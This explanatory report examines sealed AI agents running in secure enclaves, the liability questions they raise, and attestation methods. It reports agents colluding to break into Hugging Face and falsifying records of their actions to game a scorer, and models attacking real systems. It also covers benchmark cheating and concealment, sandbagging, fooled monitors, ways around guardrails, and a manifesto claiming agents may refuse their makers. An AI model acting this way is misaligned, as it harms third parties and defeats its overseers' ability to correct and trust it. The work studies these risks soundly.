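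Freezing the funds would be hard because no bank holds the grants agent's $100,000 and nobody outside the enclave has the key. A court could order the host to switch off the machine, but that might only make the money inaccessible. For a court to make the program pay the family, the developer would have to build a channel for court commands before launch and declare it as an exception to the agent's independence.

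### California's rule on blaming the machine

California has barred the simplest version of the developer's excuse, that the AI acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the person suing, and bars them from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

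The ban leaves defendants every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and they can still show that other people were at fault. Two business groups had complained that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of an earlier version, that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. In September 2025, senators clarified the point by adding the wording that preserves these defences, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

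The law barred a defence that the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of nobody winning with. The committee's example of an attempt was a Canadian case. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

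If the injured child's family sued the developer in California, she could not defend herself by saying that the agent chose the committee on its own, even with a valid attestation quote. But if the family alleged that she had ordered the payment to please a friend, the quote could help her show that she had no way to do so. She could also argue that the committee caused the injury, or that no reasonable person would have foreseen it. The dispute would then turn to whether she tested the agent before launch and why nothing in its prompt or code excluded explosives.

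### Software that nobody controls

A US federal appeals court has treated the absence of control as decisive, in a case about a different legal question. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. Its developers could at first change the main contracts. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which left at least twenty contracts that no one could ever alter or remove. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

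The sanctions law lets the government block *property* in which a foreign person or country has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) held for a three-judge panel that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them. Ownership requires some power over a thing, including the power to keep others away from it, and nobody could stop anyone from using these contracts. The North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money under the sanctions.

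The lower court had compared the Tornado Cash contracts to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it, whereas the Tornado Cash developers had no such control over the contracts. The grants agent looks more like the vending machine by that test, because it runs on one host's computer and the host can unplug it. The developer can't, but the court's reasoning requires that nobody have control, and an enclave removes only the developer's control. The comparison is loose because the judges were interpreting one sanctions law and did not consider what the developers owed to anyone.

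Prosecutors pursued the developers separately. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months. The court found that the software did what its makers had built it to do, and that they should have included a way to act against abuse if they wanted one. Pertsev appealed. In the United States, a Manhattan jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm then asked the judge to set the conviction aside.

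These outcomes are compatible with the appeals court's ruling. Willett found that nobody could now control the contracts, while the criminal courts had to decide what the developers had done. Storm's case is a poor test of whether developers remain responsible for software after withdrawing from it completely, because he and his colleagues had not done so. They kept running the website through which many people reached the contracts after 2020, and prosecutors relied partly on that. The Dutch judgment goes further towards holding people responsible for making something they could not stop.

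### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, although nobody had told them to. California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Its claims are still allegations.

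The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, left out or removed the safeguards that its public models have, and tested them without proper oversight in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

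The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of improper gains, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. In Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

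That objection could help either side. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the others. But a risk the whole industry has recognised is easier to foresee.

OpenAI's position differs from the grants developer's because OpenAI ran the test and could have watched the agents and stopped them. The allegations about missed warnings depend on that power, but those about launching dangerous models into a weak environment do not. A plaintiff could make similar allegations about the launch against a developer who sealed an agent without testing it. That developer could not have missed warnings, because she built the agent so that none could reach her in time to act, but the plaintiff's lawyer would probably begin by asking why she built it that way.

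## Why independence does not show alignment

The developer could tell the lawyer that she sealed the agent so that nobody, including herself, could corrupt it. That is a respectable reason, but it is easy to read too much into it. People who distrust a financial adviser often suspect that someone pays him to push certain products. If they learn that nobody does, they relax because they assume he is otherwise competent and fairly honest. That assumption is in doubt for an agent, even if nobody controls it.

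An agent is *aligned* if its aims and conduct fit the intentions or values they are supposed to serve. Donors can read in the grants agent's prompt that it should pay for whatever would most benefit the public. A proof of independence contains no evidence about whether the agent does this.

### Any policy that ignores its operator

Let h be everything the agent has read through ordinary channels and u everything an operator has sent through privileged ones. The agent's policy σ gives its choice, or the odds of each choice, for every h and u. The agent passes the non-interference test if

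σ(h, u) = σ(h, nothing) for every h and u

An agent meets the definition of independence if it ignores u and picks winners from the applications alone, whatever rule g it uses to pick them. If ten people apply each week, there are 10,000 possible sequences of winners in the first four weeks, and each would be produced by some independent agent. One such agent funds the most useful project each week, and another funds the least useful.

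Turning the first agent into the second takes very little work. The developer could change "most" to "least" in the prompt, or replace the model's weights with ones trained to favor waste, then publish and launch the new version. The measurement changes because the files have changed, but the hardware signs the new quote just as it signed the old one, and a verifier who rebuilds the published program gets a match at every step. The verifier now has two valid quotes with different hashes, and cannot tell from the hashes which agent wastes the money.

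Alignment doesn't imply independence either. Suppose an operator warns the agent through a maintenance port that this week's favourite charity is fake. An agent that checks the warning serves the donors better than one that ignores it, but checking the warning makes it fail the independence test.

A proof could still be indirect evidence of alignment if well-behaved agents came with proofs more often than badly behaved ones. Suppose developers sealed 30% of their well-behaved agents and 15% of their badly behaved ones. Learning that an agent was sealed would then double the odds that it behaved well. But developers might also seal agents to avoid having to answer for them, and then the odds could fall. The effect depends on which agents developers tend to seal, and the proof would be equally valid either way.

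### Four agents

Independence and alignment can therefore occur in any combination.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | A sealed grants agent that weighs every application fairly and pays for a village library's books | A sealed grants agent that mistakes confident prose for public benefit and mostly pays professional fundraisers |
| **Controlled** | A grants agent on an ordinary server, whose developer logs in once, to stop a payment to a fake charity | MJ Rathbun, whose operator could message it at any time but probably never ordered its attack on a matplotlib maintainer |

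An agent can favor the fundraisers without anyone having intended it. The developer may have written a fair prompt and picked a popular model, and the model's bias toward polished writing led the agent to pay them. A quote helps a verifier distinguish the sealed agents from the other two, but it would have the same form for the agent that pays the library and the one that pays the fundraisers.

The table judges alignment by the agent's published purpose. Some agents would be classified differently under another standard. If the developer logged in and ordered the agent on the ordinary server to pay her cousin, and it obeyed, it would be aligned with her wishes but not with the donors'. People who call an agent aligned should therefore say whose wishes they mean.

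### Misconduct that nobody ordered

The misaligned sealed agent is hypothetical, but there is now good evidence that agents do harmful things on their own initiative. None of these agents had been proven independent. Their developers or testers could have stopped them, and some had instructions to break into a practice target. The studies address the narrower question of whether agents commit serious misconduct only when an operator orders it.

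#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. Two of the three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, a safety research group.

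OpenAI had given the agents security exercises and meant to keep them apart. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing score anyway. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

The agents' main motive seems to have been curiosity about the scoring. They had worked out the correct answers within hours, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

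The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active on the shared message board, more than 90% soon took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least one saw that the activity was malicious and stayed out.

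At least a fifth of the agents also showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified them on a small scale. Their written reasoning about this concerned fooling the automatic scorer. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered only seven questions, agreed with the company. OpenAI set the period and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They could not run the main model themselves, and they had to leave much of the reading to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of the activity. A great many records support the broad outline, but the finer claims about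 motive are less secure.

For a sealed agent, the influence of the other agents matters as much as the misconduct. Proof that no human controls the agent does not rule out persuasion by hundreds of other programs it meets on an open network.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic (2026) studied a different kind of case, in which each model worked alone. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the environment and it was connected to the internet.

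Claude Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It published malicious software in a public repository, fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. A third model, which Anthropic built for internal research, stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real. But when researchers reran that moment, the model usually carried on, so its restraint may have been luck.

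Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue (*biased reasoning*), and they pursued the task even when this could do harm (*recklessness*). The evidence for biased reasoning comes from experiments in which researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet. The model then acknowledged more often that it might be hurting someone, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

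Those experiments also give reason to be cautious about the Hugging Face findings, because an agent's written reasons may not be what causes its behavior. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no aim beyond the assigned task. That is reassuring about the risk of plotting, but less so about sealed agents, because they will also have assigned tasks, and an agent can do a great deal of damage while trying only to finish its task.

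During these runs, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours, no human wrote anything between the model's actions, so purging the operator's messages would leave the histories unchanged. The models still weren't independent, because non-interference must hold for every possible history, and the staff could have intervened in some of them. But an enclave with the same prompt and internet connection would not have prevented the attacks, because there was no order for it to block.

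#### How much models differ

Dramatic incidents don't show how common such conduct is or whether it varies between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, is more useful for that. One of its benchmarks tests 20 models on the same 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete a task.

| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
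|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Most of these figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also describes one of the scenarios. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

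Small differences in the table mean little, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. But neither the uncertainty in the figures nor this possible conflict of interest could plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

This gap illustrates the any-policy argument with real models. If OpenAI sealed an agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra and Google sealed one built on Gemini 3.8 Flash, both companies could prove equally well that no operator was steering their agents. The developer of the grants agent has a further problem. She needs a model with public weights, and the four such models in the test cheated in a sixth to nearly half of their runs.

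The percentages do not predict how often the grants agent would cheat, since nobody knows how often it would have the chance. It might have a chance to cheat if the program asked it to grade its past grants and use the grades to guide later ones, because the easiest way to get a good record would be to mark every skate park a success.

A rule in the published prompt against cheating would help less than a donor might hope. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a September review by the research institute MIRI, notes that agents sometimes ignore such rules even while mentioning them in their reasoning. Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated may not help either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, and all five cheated. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that most would not admit it when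 asked.

### The loss of correction

So far independence has looked irrelevant to alignment. Some critics argue that it actually makes misalignment worse, because the people who can no longer control the agent include those who could have corrected it.

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed developers, founders and experts involved with agents of this kind. They say that locking an agent in an enclave arguably amplifies the harm if its decisions are flawed or someone hacks it, especially if it has no kill switch. The enclave that prevents people from stealing the agent's wallet key also prevents them from fixing its flaws.

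Suppose that after ten weeks, with $90,000 left, the grants agent starts to pay only professional fundraisers. If nobody can correct it or switch it off, it will misspend all of the money. If an operator has a 20% chance of noticing and fixing the fault each week, the average loss is about $5,000.

That comparison is too favorable to operators, though, because it assumes that they pay attention. An operator who can intervene but doesn't know that anything is wrong is not much better than no operator. If the operator had a 2% chance of noticing each week, the average loss would be about $42,000. The real cases suggest that even well-funded companies can be slow to notice problems. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, when it was collecting records for METR. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the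 fact, and found that the monitor also accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation.

Still, a company that discovers its model has misbehaved can act on it. OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack and restricted access to it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's later models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain the improvement. A developer who had sealed an agent together with the older model, with no way to update it, couldn't install the safer one.

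Careful testing before launch reduces this risk but does not remove it. Anthropic tests its models at length, yet it says this testing did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. A developer with only a laptop will presumably miss more problems than Anthropic did.

Complaints may not be enough to correct the agent. People can submit them through the web form, and the program can store them, but Hu and colleagues point out that current agents don't really learn from experience, because negative feedback goes into memory while the model stays the same. The same model, which rates confident prose highly, would also judge whether the complaints had merit, and it might give the most weight to those written by professional fundraisers.

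Some control usually remains with other parties. The host can switch off the machine, but that stops the good payments along with the bad ones. If the agent rents its model from an outside company, that company can replace the model or close the account. To build an agent that nobody could stop, a developer would have to remove these parties' control as well.

### Buterin and Nous Research

The most prominent recent version of the criticism came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced the Automaton. CryptoRank quotes his claim that it was the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. Two days later Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong," and objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs".

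Buterin gave two reasons, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). Today, AI that runs without people produces "slop" instead of solving their problems. Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, running it without people will raise the risk of an irreversible, bad outcome for humanity. He had argued earlier that systems with more human input give safer and better results, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead*.

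Nous Research had made nearly the opposite case in 2024. Its announcement of tee_hee_he compares an agent whose makers hold its passwords to a child on training wheels, whose parent can still make the child do things. It describes AIs as subjects with their own values and purposes, and says their entitlements include "the right to refuse requests or demands that conflict with their own interests". The announcement is playful (it also calls the agent a "pet rock"), and it is hard to know how literally the makers meant it. But the idea that an agent deserves freedom from its makers is serious, and it goes well beyond the claim that followers should be able to check who is posting.

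The comparison with a child undermines the conclusion that independence shows alignment. Parents take the training wheels off a bike when their child can ride, but the procedure that sealed tee_hee_he removed human control at launch, and would have done so for any model, however badly it behaved.

The right to refuse has a similar weakness. Donors will be glad that the grants agent can refuse if the developer orders it to pay her cousin, but they will want it to obey if she orders it to stop paying a fraudster. An enclave blocks both orders before they reach the agent, so the agent doesn't refuse either one. A right to refuse would be most useful to an agent with good judgment, which an enclave doesn't provide.

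Buterin's phrase doesn't quite fit sealed agents either, because an agent's feedback distance can be long or short whoever holds its passwords. MJ Rathbun's operator could reach the agent at any time but kept telling it to handle things itself, so the distance was long. A sealed grants agent could have a short feedback distance if a panel of past winners reviewed its payments every week and could change its prompt. The developer would have to declare the panel's power before launch as an exception to the agent's independence. Buterin's argument therefore counts against launching an agent and leaving it unsupervised, and much less against keeping the wallet key from the person who launched it.

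Buterin and Nous Research also share a distrust of people who control systems and answer to no one. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes Buterin's reminder that "the point of ethereum is to set us free". By "us" he meant people, whom Ethereum was supposed to free from whoever ran the systems they depended on. The makers of tee_hee_he also distrusted unaccountable administrators, but they differ from Buterin over whether the agent should be free too.

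### When the operator is the misaligned party

That distrust supports the best reply to the argument about correction. The argument assumes that an operator who steps in will improve matters, but some operators impersonate their agents or use them to advertise tokens, and others may want to favour relatives. Hu and colleagues report that supporters of sealed agents hope to reduce both human error and centralised corruption. If the developer can log in to repair the prompt, she can also use that access to make it worse. If the agent was treating applicants fairly and she wanted it to stop, locking her out preserved its alignment.

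Independence preserves whatever policy the agent has, which helps when the agent's values are better than the operator's and does harm when they are worse. Agents will differ in how often each case occurs and how much money is at stake when it does.

The reply has a gap, because in the grants case the person who might abuse the login also wrote the prompt and picked the model. If she was already dishonest at launch, sealing the agent may only make her dishonest choices permanent, and its quote would still be valid. The reply works best when the danger arises later, for instance if an honest developer falls into debt, sells the project to someone less scrupulous, or has her password stolen. It also has some force when outsiders can inspect the design thoroughly, since they can read a prompt in advance but can't know what the developer will intend later.

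A developer can also keep partial control. She could write the program so that she can pause payments but can't pick a winner or move the money. That would have limited the damage from the agent that favoured fundraisers, and a thief would have much less to gain. But she could still use the pause to favour her cousin. If the program skipped the weeks she paused, she could pause it whenever the competition was strong and let it run in a holiday week, when her cousin had only three rivals.

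## What independence adds to trustworthiness and what other evidence is needed

A donor deciding whether to give $1,000 to the grants agent has to weigh two risks. The developer may abuse a password or pause button if she keeps one, but if she gives up all control, nobody can correct the agent's mistakes. A proof of independence is useful evidence about the risk of abuse, but the donor needs other evidence about how the agent will behave.

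### Trust, trustworthiness and trustlessness

Makers of sealed agents often call them "trustless", a word that is easy to confuse with two others. Hu and colleagues define all three:

- *Trust* is confidence that an agent or system will behave reliably and act in line with one's interests or expectations.
- *Trustworthiness* is the quality that makes it deserve this confidence, because it is likely to behave consistently as expected.
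- *Trustlessness* is the property of a system that removes the need to believe in any single third party, because people can check it for themselves.

They add that trustlessness often "merely relocates trust" to code, hardware or governance. A donor no longer has to trust the developer of the grants agent not to interfere with it, but she now needs a reason to trust Intel, whoever read the code and the company that trained the model.

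People can also trust an agent that hasn't earned their trust. Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal's supporters trust agents with no human operator because nobody can manipulate such agents. But Truth Terminal did have operators, who pasted its posts into X by hand.

Even a thermostat can behave "as expected". Donors want an agent that is also competent at judging projects, honest about what it does and disposed to serve the public, qualities that might loosely be called its character.

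#### Why people build agents they cannot control

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying agents on blockchains or in enclaves, mostly developers, founders and researchers. They recruited them by emailing known developers and asking participants to suggest others. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The team also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference. One researcher labelled the transcripts by topic, colleagues reviewed the labels, and the team grouped the labels into themes.

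Trust was the participants' main motive. Some trusted the security technology, and some distrusted any system in which a few people hold power. One thought that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". The agents that falsified records of their own actions during the Hugging Face attack are a counterexample.

Participants disagreed about what counts as a decentralised agent. One had built an agent whose email and X accounts its own developer could not open, while another noted that companies still own the models and platforms such agents use. They also described problems that many builders had not foreseen. In one experiment, adversaries flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. One participant said that proving an agent had shut down permanently was technically very difficult. Another thought their team was still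 legally responsible for its agent because the team controlled whether it kept running.

The sample is small, and people who recommend one another may think alike. The study is good evidence about why builders seal their agents, but it doesn't show that sealed agents deserve more trust than others.

### What sealing prevents

Independence rules out several kinds of fraud, as long as its engineering assumptions hold. The developer can't log in to the agent's accounts and post in its name. She can't privately override its decisions, so if it chooses to give money to the village library, she can't redirect the payment to her cousin. She can't take the money herself, because only the program can sign with the wallet key.

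The protection covers the agent's own wallet but not other wallets that hold the same token. One interview participant said that people trust these agents because the agent holds the private keys, so nobody will suddenly sell off its tokens. But the agent's developer may own far more of the token in a personal wallet, and the enclave doesn't prevent her from selling those holdings.

### Why an honest developer might give up power

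Suppose a donor believes that $1,000 does $1,200 worth of good if the agent spends it properly and none if the developer steals it. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that she will steal it, the expected value of his gift is

0.8 × $1,200 = $960

so he keeps his money. If she locks herself out, and he ignores the agent's own errors for the moment, the value rises to $1,200 and he gives. She may never have meant to steal anything, but he had no way of knowing that.

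The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by limiting their own options. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which reviews ways for agents to bind themselves, adds that a commitment is valuable only if others believe it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment *credible* when others believe its maker will follow through. A stranger has little reason to believe a bare promise to stay out of the agent's account, and much better reason to believe it when there is a valid quote for a program that competent people have read.

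*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists some older ways to make commitments credible: escrow payments, assurance contracts (under which people typically pay only if enough others do) and ordinary legal contracts. But *Conditional Recall* notes that legal contracts leave some situations unspecified and cost a lot to enforce, and that reputation works only if others can monitor behaviour accurately and the person cares enough about the future. A proof of independence is therefore most useful when the developer is anonymous, lives beyond the reach of the donor's courts or may soon disappear. It is less useful for a charity with a long history and published accounts.

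Sealed agents could also make commitments to each other. In *program equilibrium*, an idea from game theory, players commit to programs and inspect one another's before they interact. Two programs could both have the rule "cooperate if the other program has this same rule". This doesn't work if a player can change their program after the inspection or if nobody can fully inspect it. An enclave prevents such changes, but it doesn't make a neural network easier to inspect.

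Commitments can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems able to make them could prevent recourse in high-stakes situations and enable extortion. Suppose a criminal seals an agent that will publish a hospital's patient records on Friday unless it receives a ransom. Normally the hospital could hope that he would lose his nerve or accept less. But if he has proved that he can't stop the agent, the hospital has nobody to bargain with.

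### When independence lowers the risk

Whether donors are safer with a sealed agent depends on who would otherwise be in control. Let a be the chance that an operator abuses their access in a given year, b the chance that the agent makes a serious error, and c the share of serious errors that an operator would catch in time. If these chances are small, they roughly add up:

risk with an operator ≈ a + b(1 − c)

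risk without an operator ≈ b

Independence therefore lowers the risk only if

a > bc

That is, the operator has to be more likely to abuse the agent than to save donors from one of its errors. Suppose b is 5% and c is 60%, so bc is 3%.

| Chance of abuse (a) | Risk with an operator | Risk without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 5% |
| 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% |

With these invented numbers, donors should want an anonymous developer with a 10% chance of abuse to lock herself out, and a careful charity with a 1% chance to keep its login.

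The comparison treats all failures as equally bad, but accounting for their severity can change the answer. Suppose a dishonest operator would steal $50,000, while a serious error would cost $5,000. The charity's operator then adds an expected loss of $500 a year (1% of $50,000) and prevents one of $150 (3% of $5,000), so even the charity should seal its agent. If the errors could injure people, keeping the operator might again be the better choice.

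The formula also assumes perfect hardware. If there is a chance h that someone breaks into the enclave and misuses the agent, the risk without an operator is about b + h, and independence helps only if a > bc + h. With h at 2%, the chance of abuse would have to exceed 5% rather than 3%.

The chance a includes only abuse after launch. If the developer wrote the prompt to favour her cousin, the resulting payments count towards b, and sealing the agent doesn't prevent them.

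Code can catch some errors without giving anyone a power to abuse. If an automatic rule caught a fifth of the serious errors, the risk without an operator would fall from 5% to 4%. One developer told Hu and colleagues about such a rule, which stops an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. However, market value measures what investors think of an agent, so the rule would not stop a fraudulent agent whose price was rising.

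A proof of independence can lower the overall risk of dealing with an agent, though it gives no reason to think the agent more competent, honest or well disposed. For the anonymous developer's donors, sealing cuts that risk by more than half.

### A true record and a good decision

To estimate b, donors need evidence about what the agent does. The simplest kind is a public record that model X received input Y and gave answer Z. Allen and colleagues explain that putting such a record on a blockchain does little to make Z trustworthy, because it doesn't prove that X produced Z. An enclave or a cryptographic proof could establish that, but the record still wouldn't show the model's reasoning or whether the model meets its users' expectations or a community's norms.

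For example, a donor might have proof that the grants model read twenty applications and picked one from a professional fundraiser, but still not know whether it was a good choice. Researchers have developed several kinds of evidence that go further, but each supports a narrower claim than its name might suggest.

### Proof that a filter ran

A *guardrail* is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Developers can claim to use one, but the agent's users can't tell whether it is running. Jin and colleagues designed *proof-of-guardrail* so that users can check this without seeing the developer's private prompt or code.

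The enclave first loads a wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The wrapper's code is public, and the measurement covers it. The developer then loads her agent into the wrapper, which handles everything that goes in or out. When the agent answers a message x with a response r, the wrapper obtains a quote that contains the measurement and Hash(x, r). The user verifies the quote in the usual way and checks that the hash matches the conversation she saw. If both checks pass, the response came through that guardrail.

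Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating with OpenClaw agents. The checks detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 trials, a changed byte in the quote in all 100, and a changed response in all 100. Any system with sound hashes and signatures should detect these changes, so the trials mainly show that the researchers built theirs correctly. Running in the enclave increased response times by 34% on average and required a larger machine, which cost $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01.

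The proof is only as useful as the guardrail. One that they tested, Llama Guard 3, scored an F1 of 0.56 on unsafe content. F1 combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The guardrail flagged 54% of the unsafe examples (its recall), and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe (its precision). It also flagged 11% of the safe examples. If the grants agent used a guardrail this accurate to reject dangerous projects, the guardrail would miss nearly half of them and block about one safe project in nine. Llama Guard 3 is an old model and newer filters may do better, but the village firework display could have come with a valid proof that a guardrail had checked it.

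Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can practise on her own copy until she finds a way past it, instead of relying on its mistakes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. The measurement also doesn't cover the private agent, which might run commands inside the enclave to get around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting what the developer loads to text that can't run as code.

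They warn that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They advise users to insist on guardrails that have done well in research and attack tests, because a weak guardrail can come with an equally valid proof.

### Attested test scores

A company can publish its model's score on a safety test and then give users a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step protocol to prevent this.

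1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit, an enclave makes a compressed version and signs the hashes of both.
2. **Audit.** The company loads the encrypted model into an enclave, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions and scoring code. Neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score.
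3. **Use.** When someone later sends the model a question, an enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the signed statements. It returns the answer with a signature that links it to the score.

Schnabl and colleagues' protocol supports the claim that the model answering a user got a particular score on a particular test. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for the company to train the model on the answers. The researchers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the protocol in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

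Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's enclaves. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but according to their listed prices, that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics processor.

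A valid audit can mislead in several ways. For one, the protocol lets a company audit a compressed version of its model and deploy the full one, so the score may belong to a slightly different model from the one in use. In the prototype's tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9%, while their rates of toxic output were 2.4% and 2.6%. Two models with similar averages may still disagree about a particular case, such as the cousin's application.

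A test can also miss rare faults. The prototype used 500 prompts for each test, so a fault that appears once in 10,000 prompts would have about a 5% chance of showing up (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Schnabl and colleagues also mention that models may deliberately underperform in evaluations, in which case a low score on a test of dangerous abilities would be falsely reassuring.

The main problem with the audit is its limited relevance to the grants agent. It would test the agent's model but not its prompt, tools or memory, and an agent whose model never writes anything toxic can still pay professional fundraisers every week.

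### Attested property cards

A *model card* is a short public document about a model's training, performance and limits. Readers normally have to trust the company's claims. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) instead has an enclave compute each property and sign the result. It also proposes *inference cards*, which link a single answer to the model and input that produced it.

One property they can attest is a type of fairness called *demographic parity*, which compares how often a model turns down two groups:

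fairness gap = |P(rejection in group 1) − P(rejection in group 2)|

If the grants model rejected 95% of villages and 95% of cities in a test, the gap would be zero. But the party that wants the card supplies the test data. A developer who wanted to hide a preference for skate parks could supply 1,000 applications that don't mention skate parks, and the enclave would sign a card with a perfect score on which every number was true.

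Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a single attestation may not be useful in practice. For instance, proof that a model gave a certain answer is useful only to someone who knows how good the model is. They propose linking attestations through shared hashes. The model's hash connects the answer to an accuracy score, and the hash of the test data connects that score to a certificate from a trusted organisation, which vouches that the data suit the purpose. An enclave can't judge whether data are suitable, so people have to, and anyone relying on the accuracy score must trust whoever signs the certificate.

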